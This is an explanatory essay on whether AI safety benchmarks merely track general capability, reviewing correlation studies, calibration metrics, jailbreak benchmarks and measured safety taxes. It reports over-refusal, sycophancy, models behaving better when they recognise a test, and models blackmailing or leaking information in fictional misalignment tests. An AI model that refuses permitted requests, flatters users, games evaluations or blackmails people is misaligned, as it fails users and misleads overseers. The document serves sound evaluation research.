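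| GCG | Resisting jailbreaks that an algorithm generates | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (three parts) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −81.1% to −87.5% | −83.0% to −91.1% |

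Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks closely track general capability. Their main results cover 22 benchmarks and metrics, counting WMDP's three parts as one, and eleven of these have correlations above 40%. One of the eleven, a set of altered language questions called AdvGLUE++, is only slightly above that threshold at 45.8%. The proportion also depends on which benchmarks they picked, so it isn't an estimate for all safety benchmarks in use.

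A negative correlation means that more capable models get worse safety scores. This is expected for WMDP, because the benchmark counts correct answers about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security as failures, and more capable models know more about most subjects. The negative correlation for sycophancy is more worrying, because the scoring doesn't force more capable models to agree with their users. MACHIAVELLI's correlation is also negative, but its scores differ little between models.

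A low correlation with general capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A test that gave each model a random score would probably have a correlation near zero across a large panel of models, and it would be useless for measuring safety.

### Why about half the benchmarks failed

Many of the benchmarks with high correlations consist of questions with right answers, most clearly GPQA and QuALITY. Researchers use these two to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. For example, an experiment might test whether a person who can't answer a physics question can get the correct answer from a model that can. That experiment would measure oversight, but a model's own GPQA score only measures how well it answers science questions, so a higher score is a capability gain even if it is reported as progress in oversight.

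The MT-Bench correlation fits the earlier point that users prefer smarter models. Chat training alone doesn't explain it, because the correlation is still 64.2% among base models, and some of the best base models outscored many chat models.

Tests of resistance to attack can turn into capability tests as models improve. ANLI consists of questions chosen because they fooled the best language models of the time, and newer models get more of them right because they are better at reading comprehension. AdvGLUE takes questions from an ordinary language benchmark, GLUE, and adds misspellings, distracting sentences and other changes. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions, so the changes did not make the benchmark less correlated with general capability. In vision, accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult,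 also correlates closely with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, at 97.9%.

Attacks that search for a particular weakness gave different results. For PGD, an algorithm that looks for the small change to an image that most increases a model's error, the correlation with general capability was −41.8%. The models tested included many copies of the same network with different amounts of adversarial training. This training lowers ordinary accuracy, which probably explains part of the negative correlation.

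The correlation between jailbreak results and general capability depends heavily on whether the panel contains base or chat models. With human-written jailbreaks, it is −79.2% for base models and −31.4% for chat models. One likely reason is that base models have had no training to refuse, so a more capable one gives a better answer to a harmful request. Companies train their chat models to refuse in different ways and to different degrees, which would weaken the link with capability.

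Ren and colleagues also suggest distinguishing between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what is morally relevant, and stronger models are better at this. MACHIAVELLI records what a model does when harmful conduct would help it win a game. A model could do well on ETHICS and badly on MACHIAVELLI. But Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. In their own results, the part of ETHICS about duties has a correlation of only 38.8% with general capability, although it too tests moral knowledge.

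A benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on which questions are used and how answers are scored. The correlation is −37.3% for BBQ's ambiguous questions and 76.8% for its reading comprehension questions. When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, the correlation is 32.8% if a judge scores only whether the answers are true, and 72.9% if the answers must also be informative. A model can score well on truth alone without any knowledge by replying "I have no comment", because that reply contains nothing false.

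Instruction-following benchmarks show a milder version of this pattern. The correlation is 57.8% for IFEval, which checks simple requirements such as a word count, and 41.6% for the basic part of RuLES, in which models must keep to the rules of a scenario. It falls to 16.1% in the part of RuLES where a user tries to trick the model into breaking the rules.

Ren and colleagues use such cases to argue against choosing research topics by intuition. For several areas, they present plausible arguments on both sides before reporting the correlations. On robustness, one could argue that resistance to attack is separate from capability, because people can become more resistant to poison without becoming more intelligent. One could also argue that a robust model generalises better and that generalising is the essence of intelligence. Each argument fits some benchmarks but not others. Ren and colleagues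 therefore recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.

### Two measures of calibration

Whether a safety metric tracks capability can depend on the choice of formula, as calibration shows. Ren and colleagues compared two common measures of how far a model's confidence is from perfect calibration. Lower scores are better on both.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome. In its simplest form, it uses only the model's confidence in the answer it picks, and the outcome is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy at each level of confidence.

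To see how the measures differ, take all the answers to which a model gives confidence *c*, and suppose that a fraction *p* of them are right. The squared error is (1 − *c*)² for each right answer and *c*² for each wrong one, so the average is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The calibration term, (*c* − *p*)², is zero when confidence matches accuracy. The refinement term, *p*(1 − *p*), doesn't depend on the stated confidence. It is 0.25 when half the answers are right and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The Brier score is the sum of both terms, averaged over every level of confidence. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average calibration term, so it leaves refinement out.

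A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A second model that gets 90% right and always states 100% confidence is overconfident, with an RMS calibration error of 10 percentage points, yet its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The overconfident model gets the better (lower) Brier score because it answers more questions correctly.

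The same thing happened across the real panels. For calibration, Ren and colleagues used accuracy on the same dataset in place of the capabilities score, and reversed the Brier score and RMS calibration error so that higher meant better calibrated. On MMLU, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for RMS error. For vision models on ImageNet, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in calibration when its model had only become more accurate. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

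RMS calibration error still correlates with accuracy in some cases. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the correlation was 47.9% for chat models, above the 40% cutoff that Ren and colleagues use for a low correlation. It fell to −7.0% after temperature tuning, which adjusts a single number to make all of a model's confidence levels more or less extreme.

### Evidence from newer models

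These results come from models that developers have since replaced, such as Llama-2 and Qwen-1.5. The main analysis also left out closed models, partly because their developers don't release the probabilities that some of the tests need. Most of the capability benchmarks would be too easy for current models. GPT-4o, which Ren and colleagues tested separately, already scored 100% on one of the twelve and 95.8% on another.

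A single capability score still summarizes newer models reasonably well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates one for each model and finds that it predicts benchmark results well overall. However, a principal component analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, which describes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Anthropic's Claude models.

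Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to a rerun in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models. They then compared the model rankings from every pair of benchmarks, rather than calculating a capabilities score. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others that were supposed to measure the same safety property. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlations with capability were strongly negative. The overall findings held in separate analyses of the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after it.

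Desai and colleagues' result for bias seems to conflict with that of Ren and colleagues, who found low correlations between bias benchmarks and general capability. This is partly because Desai and colleagues averaged BBQ's ambiguous and reading comprehension questions into one accuracy score, which behaved more like a reasoning benchmark than a bias benchmark. Even the ambiguous questions require some reasoning. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

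Desai and colleagues also found that how a benchmark is scored affects which others it agrees with. Two benchmarks that both use a language model as the judge tend to rank models similarly, and sharing a judging method predicted agreement better than sharing a concept did. A multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than other tests of refusal. Some safety benchmarks may therefore track capability partly because they have the same format as an exam.

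Safety results are also harder to reduce to one number than capability results. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three distinct abilities. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, and three explained 77%. The analysis differs from Ren and colleagues', so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but these results suggest that "safety" has no single correlation with capability.

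Newer tests of model behavior have mostly found low or negative correlations with capability, as in 2024. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether models under pressure say things they don't believe. Across 27 models, the correlation with training compute was 87.3% for accuracy and −59.9% for honesty. A truthfulness benchmark that mixed the two could hide the decline in honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how prone AI agents are to risky actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models.

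The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* notes that TruthfulQA scores were less closely tied to scale among weaker models, and predicts that resistance to sycophancy will also come to rise with capability. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored the severity of sycophancy in three generations of Google's Gemini models. Without special instructions, average severity rose from 1.90 in generation 2.0 to 2.64 in 2.5, then fell to 2.01 in 3.0, while reasoning scores rose sharply. Sycophancy therefore did not worsen steadily, as the 2024 correlation might suggest, or improve as predicted. A single direct instruction made more difference than a new generation, reducing average severity across the models from 2.21 to 1.16.

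*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how well models, including some of the most recent, apply human rights to people's actual lives. It scores capability and avoiding harm separately. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, by 0.54 points, but was barely better at avoiding harm than Kimi K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but was slightly worse at avoiding harm.

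The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a public dashboard that ranks models separately on capability and risk. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first on the text and vision capability rankings but ninth for safety, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second on capability and came first for safety. Some difference between the rankings is expected, because the risk ranking includes MASK, MACHIAVELLI and a test of miscalibration, all of which measure properties that had low or negative correlations with capability or compute in earlier panels.

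The choice of metric matters as much for AI agents as it did for calibration. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) evaluated eight agents that operate phones and found that one measure had a correlation of 0.906 with general capability, while another had a correlation of 0.239. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in R-Judge, which asks models to read records of what agents did and decide whether they were unsafe. R-Judge's main metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Across 20 models from 2024 and 2025, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. The correlation was only 0.16 for specificity, the share of harmless records that a model recognises as harmless. In an earlier test of just nine models, Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.85 for specificity.

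## What a correlation across models can and cannot show

A capabilities correlation measures how closely two rankings of existing models agree. Ren and colleagues also use it to argue about what safety researchers should work on. They call their argument a "bitter lesson", after an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who observed that AI methods that can use more computing power eventually overtake methods designed to get the most out of a fixed amount. Similarly, safety researchers could spend years fixing a flaw that larger models would not have.

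### The "bitter lesson" argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark measures a safety property that matters.
2. Among existing models, scores on the benchmark rise with general capability.
3. The property will therefore keep improving as models become more capable.
4. Models will become more capable whatever safety researchers do.
5. Safety researchers should therefore leave this property to others and work on properties that capability doesn't improve, or makes worse.

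The safest of these assumptions is that models will keep becoming more capable. The rest of the argument can fail in several places, and Ren and colleagues point out some of them.

A safety benchmark may not measure the property it is meant to measure. If a truthfulness test mostly rewards accuracy, for instance, its correlation with capability could lead people to leave honesty to capabilities researchers, even though *The MASK Benchmark* reports that honesty fell as training compute rose. F1, the R-Judge metric that closely tracks capability, has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. It would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct because that share of the records is unsafe, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.527/1.527. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell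 safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If more capable models recognise safety tests more often and behave better during them, safety scores will rise with capability even if the models' behaviour in ordinary use does not improve.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to diagnostic benchmarks. A developer who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon should test it even if the results correlate closely with general capability. The correlation is relevant only to whether researchers should aim for a higher score.

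A correlation among today's models may also weaken or disappear in later ones. In the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, co-author adamk says the team doesn't claim that its correlations will hold for more capable models or for models trained with new safety techniques. adamk calls the correlations a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist. That is a sensible use for them, but the third step needs a much stronger claim.

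Even if safety performance keeps improving with general capabilities, it may improve too little. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's example, anomaly detection improved with accuracy but still needed its own research.

The slope is more useful here than the correlation. A commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that the two are closely related. For a straight line fitted to the scores,

slope = correlation × (spread of safety scores / spread of capability scores),

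where spread means standard deviation. Suppose two safety benchmarks both have a correlation of 0.8, and capability scores have a spread of 10 points. If the first benchmark's scores also have a spread of 10 points, a model that is 10 points more capable will score about 8 points higher on it. If the other's scores have a spread of only one point, the same model will gain less than one point. nostalgebraist suggested reporting the spread directly, or using the slope alone. adamk agreed that the spread was the more natural thing to describe, and added that when it is small, targeted safety work can usually make a comparatively large difference. But there are exceptions, and a small spread may also have nothing to do with how good the benchmark is.

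Safety work on a property may also be the reason it correlates with capability, so the correlation doesn't show that the work is redundant. Ren and colleagues recommend judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes a safety property rise with capability. If developers widely adopt a technique that does this for resistance to attack, researchers can move on to other problems. A high correlation may therefore mean that safety research has succeeded, and the property may stop improving if developers stop using the results.

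Nor is an uncorrelated property necessarily a good topic. Measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. If a benchmark's reliability is *R*, meaning the correlation between two independent runs of an equivalent test, then

measured correlation ≈ true correlation × √*R*,

assuming that the capabilities score has no error of its own. A property with a true correlation of 0.80 would show a correlation of only 0.40 on a benchmark with a reliability of 0.25. That is Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation, so a sufficiently bad test of a capability could pass for a test of something else.

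### Capability or safety training

Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations may reflect the history of AI development more than properties of the benchmarks. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have probably had more safety training. Safety scores could then rise with capability even if capability did nothing to raise them.

A simple model shows how this works. Let *C* be a model's capability, *T* the amount of safety training it has had and *S* its safety score, with

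*S* = *aC* + *bT*.

Here *a* is the effect of capability and *b* the effect of safety training. If *C* and *T* both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of *r* with each other, the correlation between capability and safety is

(*a* + *br*) / √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*abr*).

Suppose capability has no effect (*a* = 0), training does (*b* = 1), and more capable models have usually had more training (*r* = 0.8). The correlation is 0.8, all of it due to training. Now suppose capability helps (*a* = 0.5) and *b* is still 1, but more capable models have usually had less training (*r* = −0.5). The numerator is 0.5 − 0.5, so the correlation is zero.

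This second case is a problem for *PropensityBench*, which took its near-zero correlation as evidence that making models more capable doesn't inherently make them safer. The conclusion may be true, but the correlation can't establish it, because differences in training may cancel out a helpful effect of capability.

shash42 also noted that the signs could change. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because more capable models have more hazardous knowledge. If developers start removing this knowledge from their best models, the correlation could become positive without any change to the questions.

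Finally, shash42 warned that people could lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing which models to include. For example, five models, ordered from most to least capable, might rank second, first, third, fifth and fourth for safety, which gives a rank correlation of 0.80. A sixth model might be the least capable but have had so much safety training that it ranks first for safety. With that model included, the squared rank differences add up to 34 and the correlation falls to 1 − 204/210, or about 0.03, so the benchmark now appears to measure safety independently of capability.

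adamk accepted that the correlations don't show causes, and that they depend on both the models and the capability benchmarks used. The proposed remedy was to compare models from a single class, meaning models made with the same mix of techniques, or even from a single family. An earlier draft by Ren and colleagues had put more emphasis on this. Separating base models from chat models is a rough version of it, though adamk says the differences between the two were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected. Comparing within a family would hold much of the training constant, but most families are small. Of the 26 chat models, eight are versions of Qwen-1.5, and no other family has more than three.

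### Two methods that the correlation would misjudge

A method's capability externality is the effect that method has on the capability of one model. A correlation across models describes differences among models that companies have built in many ways, so even a perfectly measured correlation would not measure that effect. Two imaginary projects show how much the correlation and the externality can differ.

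A developer has a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states 100% confidence in every answer. Its Brier score, on which lower is better, is 0.40, of which 0.16 is due to overconfidence. The developer lowers the stated confidence to 60%, which improves the score to 0.24 without changing any answers. Because Brier scores track accuracy closely across chat models, a funder relying on that correlation would dismiss this as capabilities work, even though its capabilities externality is zero.

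In the other project, a team trains a model to resist jailbreaks by reasoning through each request before answering, so that it can detect harmful requests hidden in innocent-looking prompts. The model withstands many more attacks. It also reasons this way on other tasks, and gains ten points on mathematics and coding. The team reports its results on GCG, a jailbreak benchmark whose scores didn't rise with capability across models. The same funder would approve the project as clearly separate from capabilities, although its externality is large.

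Ren and colleagues accept part of this, since they allow the Brier score for comparing methods on a single model. But they worry that researchers won't keep to single-model comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving capability is an easy way to raise the score. This happened in research on image corruption, such as blur and noise. Early researchers proposed safety metrics that controlled for a classifier's general ability, but later work drifted towards metrics that correlate more strongly with capabilities. Ren and colleagues therefore want benchmarks that control for capability by design, as RMS calibration error does.

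This is a good reason to prefer such benchmarks for comparing companies' finished models. It doesn't help with the jailbreak project, whose benchmark already has a low correlation. To find that externality, someone would have to test the model's mathematics and coding before and after the training.

### How correlations changed as a panel grew

Wang and colleagues showed in July 2026 how much a correlation can depend on which models are in the panel. They asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. Besides R-Judge, they used AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful multi-step tasks and scores how much of each they complete.

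Across 18 models, the share of harmless R-Judge records that a model recognized as harmless had a correlation of only +0.02 with its safety on AgentHarm. With seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which could have been explained as a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks are also too suspicious of harmless behavior. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

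The larger result wasn't stable either. The 18 models came from eight organisations, and leaving out one organisation at a time gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. So the trade-off had little support, but the evidence didn't show that the two properties were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues also compared capability, measured as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA scores, with results on a test of misalignment. The test puts models in fictional situations where they can blackmail someone or leak information, and records how often they avoid doing so over 100 decisions. Mistral-Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85% of its decisions, and o3-mini did so in 1%.

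Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and misalignment safety was −0.45, which would suggest that more capable models behave worse. Among six models added in a first follow-up, the correlation was +0.54, and among 13 added afterwards it was +0.01. Across all 40 models, it was −0.16. The correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance also rose, from +0.08 across 21 models to +0.34 across 41.

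The 95% interval for the change in the correlation runs from −0.25 to +0.78, which includes zero, so we cannot conclude that the link between capability and misalignment no longer holds in newer models. Before collecting the last 13 models, Wang and colleagues predicted that the combined correlation would fall between −0.20 and +0.25 and that its interval would exclude −0.44, their rounded figure for the original panel. The correlation fell within the predicted range, but its interval ran from −0.54 to +0.22, which includes −0.44.

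They also calculated correlations within each organisation that had at least four models, which is close to the comparison adamk recommended.

| Organisation | Models | Capability and misalignment safety | Capability and jailbreak safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
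| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Average, weighted by number of models | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The misalignment average is near zero because large positive and negative correlations cancel out. The correlations may differ because some organisations give their best models more safety training while others don't, or they may differ by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a perfectly reversed ranking like Mistral's would have a 1 in 24 chance of occurring if capability and safety were unrelated.

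Differences between organisations were easier to see. Among models with similar capability, o3-mini scored 0.99 for misalignment safety, Grok-4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Across the 33 models from organisations with at least three models each, differences between organisations accounted for about half of the variation in misalignment safety that remained after adjusting for capability, and two thirds of it in jailbreak safety. This fits the idea that training matters a great deal, but Wang and colleagues warn against treating it as a causal effect. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge and miss some of what makes an agent capable.

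Some of the correlations were robust. Across the same 20 models, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with misalignment safety. The difference is about 1.00 (95% interval 0.49 to 1.48), and it remained large when any one organisation's models were left out. For these models at least, task success and safe behaviour were clearly distinct.

AgentHarm also agreed with a separate jailbreak test after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. They ranked 19 models on both tests and on capability, removed the part of each safety ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left. The correlation was +0.72. The interval was wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, but this is good evidence that the two tests measure something in common besides capability. Both record whether models help with harmful requests, so one would hope for some agreement.

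### How uncertain one correlation is

Even without changing the panel, one can estimate how far a correlation might be from its true value. A standard method, Fisher's transformation, converts a correlation *ρ* into

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* independent models. For a correlation of 0.40, *z* is 0.424. With 26 models, the standard error is 1/√23, or 0.209, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.015 to 0.832. Converting back gives correlations from about 0.015 to 0.68. The method is designed for ordinary correlations, and the interval for a rank correlation would be slightly wider.

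A benchmark exactly at the 40% cutoff could therefore be almost unrelated to capability, or correlate with it as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with one another. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.1 on each side would require about 270 independent models.

Real models are not independent. Versions of Qwen-1.5 share much of their design and training data, so eight of them provide less evidence than eight unrelated models would. Nobody knows exactly how much less, but the table shows what would happen if the 26 chat models provided only as much evidence as 12 independent ones.

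| Benchmark | Measured correlation | 95% interval with 26 independent models | 95% interval with 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.62 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| IFEval (following simple instructions) | 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.79 | 0.01 to 0.86 |
| A benchmark at the cutoff | 0.40 | 0.015 to 0.68 | −0.23 to 0.79 |
| GCG | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 | −0.74 to 0.35 |

This problem doesn't affect the highest correlations in Ren and colleagues' results. TruthfulQA stays above the cutoff even with 12 models. Benchmarks with middling correlations could easily fall on either side of the cutoff, so "around half" is approximate even for the benchmarks they chose.

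Desai and colleagues deal with related models by resampling whole families. They repeatedly draw at random, with replacement, from the 31 families that their 53 models belong to, and recalculate the correlations each time. The spread of the results shows how much the correlations depend on which families are in the panel. The resulting interval reflects the uncertainty better than one that treats every model as independent, though it can't account for kinds of model that nobody has built yet.

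### More than one kind of safety

To rely on a single benchmark's correlation, a funder would also have to treat the benchmark as a stand-in for safety, or at least for one kind of safety. But Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often rank models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data for a set of safety benchmarks that don't closely track capability, and found that many of these also had very low correlations with one another. The exceptions were three jailbreak benchmarks, which agreed so clearly that the researchers averaged them into one score.

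*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the August 2026 study that found three abilities behind eight safety benchmarks, gives a more detailed picture. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability together with the properties of each question, using the formula

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*P* is the probability of a safe answer, *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is 50%. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, *P* is 88% for a question with *a* = 2 and 62% for one with *a* = 0.5.

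The researchers fitted this formula separately to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates. They then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations among the eight. For the 134 models with complete results, they settled on three traits:

- Refusal strictness is how readily a model turns down requests. Three benchmarks of harmful requests, including HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, measure it in one direction. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, measures it in the other.
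- Truthfulness connects TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, which was designed to test refusals.
- Contextual harm connects AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, with Health-ORSC, a benchmark about health.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness had a correlation of 0.01. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, but both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. A company can therefore raise its HarmBench score by making its model refuse more requests of every kind, but the model will probably do worse on OR-Bench-Hard.

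Averaging safety benchmarks before comparing them with capability can hide correlations. If more capable models refused less, their HarmBench scores would fall and their OR-Bench-Hard scores would rise. The average might then have no correlation with capability, even though each benchmark was strongly correlated with it.

The three traits also match how the answers were scored. All four benchmarks in the refusal group used language models as judges, both in the contextual harm group used simple text matching, and the two in the truthfulness group used other kinds of automatic scorer. Some of the structure may therefore come from the scoring methods, especially as Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored the same way tend to agree. That would explain why Do-Not-Answer was grouped with TruthfulQA rather than with the other tests of refusal.

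### A funding rule based on the correlation

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes using the correlation to decide which projects get money. A voluntary intermediary would help competing AI companies share data and computing power. It would charge a fee on each deal to cover the extra risk from faster progress, and spend the fees on alignment research. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.

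Some of the research would also advance capabilities, so Kapelko divides its effects in two:

increase in the rate of safety learning = *α*(1 − *ρ*) × spending

increase in the growth of capabilities = *κρ* × spending

Here *ρ* is the share of the work that also advances capabilities, and *α* and *κ* measure how effectively the money speeds up safety and capabilities, respectively. Kapelko sets *ρ* equal to the funded work's correlation with general capability, citing Ren and colleagues' method.

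The fund succeeds if safety research reaches a required level before the leading company is ready to deploy a dangerous system. Let *A* be the strength of the fund's help to safety in this race, and *B* the strength of the damage from leakage. *A* is larger when deployment is further away, and *B* is larger when more safety work remains. In the simpler version of Kapelko's model, the fund can succeed only if *A*(1 − *ρ*) is greater than *Bρ*, which means that *ρ* must be below

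*A* / (*A* + *B*).

If *A* is 3 and *B* is 2, the threshold is 0.6. At *ρ* = 0.5, the two sides are 1.5 and 1.0, so the fund can succeed with enough money. At *ρ* = 0.7, they are 0.9 and 1.4, and no amount of money is enough. Under a stricter account of how safety research accumulates, extremely large spending fails if there is any leakage. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose measured *ρ* is below a cutoff somewhat lower than the threshold.

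The reasoning about leakage is useful, but a benchmark correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of a project's work advances capabilities. A funder following the rule would reject the developer who corrected a model's confidence without leakage, and fund the team whose jailbreak training improved mathematics and coding.

The mistake of using a correlation as Kapelko's *ρ* is clearest when the correlation is negative. *ρ* has to be between 0 and 1, but the biology part of WMDP had a correlation of −87.5%. Putting that into the equations would send 187.5% of the funding's effect into safety and make capabilities grow more slowly. Setting *ρ* to zero would avoid this, but would assume that no project using the benchmark has any leakage.

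The rule would be hard to apply even if the correlation were the right quantity to measure. A project might use several benchmarks or none, and each benchmark's correlation depends on which models are in the panel. Applicants would have a reason to choose a panel that brought their score under the cutoff of 0.6. With a panel like Ren and colleagues', a measured correlation of 0.40 could mean a true value close to zero or well above the cutoff.

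Kapelko also suggests taking *κ* from Ren and colleagues' average capability spillover per dollar of interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside models. Ren and colleagues didn't measure spillover per dollar, and they left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Kapelko acknowledges that there is no agreed way to tell which interpretability research favours safety, and that some projects will always have some leakage. Kapelko argues that even a weak filter would do no worse than current funders, who don't measure leakage at all. But a filter can do worse if it rejects projects with no leakage and accepts projects with a lot.

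The threshold formula would still be useful to a funder with a direct estimate of *ρ*. Such an estimate would require measuring how much each project's method changes a model's capabilities.

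## Measuring what one method does to a model's capabilities

Researchers can measure a method's capability externality directly by testing one model before and after they apply it, with the same questions, instructions and amount of reasoning allowed for each answer. If *C* is the average score on a set of capability tests, then

change in capability = *C*(treated model) − *C*(comparison model).

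A gain in capabilities is an externality, and a loss is an alignment tax. The hard parts are choosing the comparison model and telling a small change from noise.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Some of the clearest recent measurements are of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers often train these models to reason in one stage and to refuse harmful requests in a second. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the second stage affects the models' reasoning.

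The researchers trained two copies of s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on different safety data. One copy learned from DirectRefusal, a dataset the team made by pairing harmful questions with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal. The other learned from 1,000 SafeChain examples, which contain much longer reasoning. Each copy went through its examples five times. The team then tested both on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that a model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

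| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered reasoning accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain halved the harmful score and lowered reasoning accuracy by 7.1 points.

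The results depended on the starting model. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, measuring accuracy only on GPQA, a science benchmark. DirectRefusal lowered both models' accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy by one point and its harmful score from 50.7 to 42.1. It lowered LIMO32B's accuracy by eight points without making the model safer; the harmful score went from 29.5 to 30.5. The team suspects that DeepSeek32B lost so little accuracy because a related DeepSeek model generated the SafeChain data, which would therefore resemble DeepSeek32B's own reasoning.

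SafeChain reported that its data made models safer and improved their reasoning on some benchmarks. Huang and colleagues later found that the same data lowered scores on every benchmark they tried. Published results for this data therefore include both a capabilities externality and a safety tax.

### Choosing a comparison model

Whether a method appears to raise or lower capabilities can depend on the baseline. The SafeChain model scored 7.1 points below s1.1-32B, but about 15.5 points above Qwen-32B-instruct, the model s1.1-32B was made from. The second comparison includes the effect of the reasoning training, so it can't isolate SafeChain's effect. A company makes the same kind of comparison when it announces that its new model is both safer and more capable than last year's.

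The model just before treatment is usually a better baseline, but any further training can change a model's abilities, whatever the training data contain. In a careful experiment, researchers would therefore also train another copy of the model as a control, using the same number of steps and the same amount of text but replacing the safety examples with ordinary ones.

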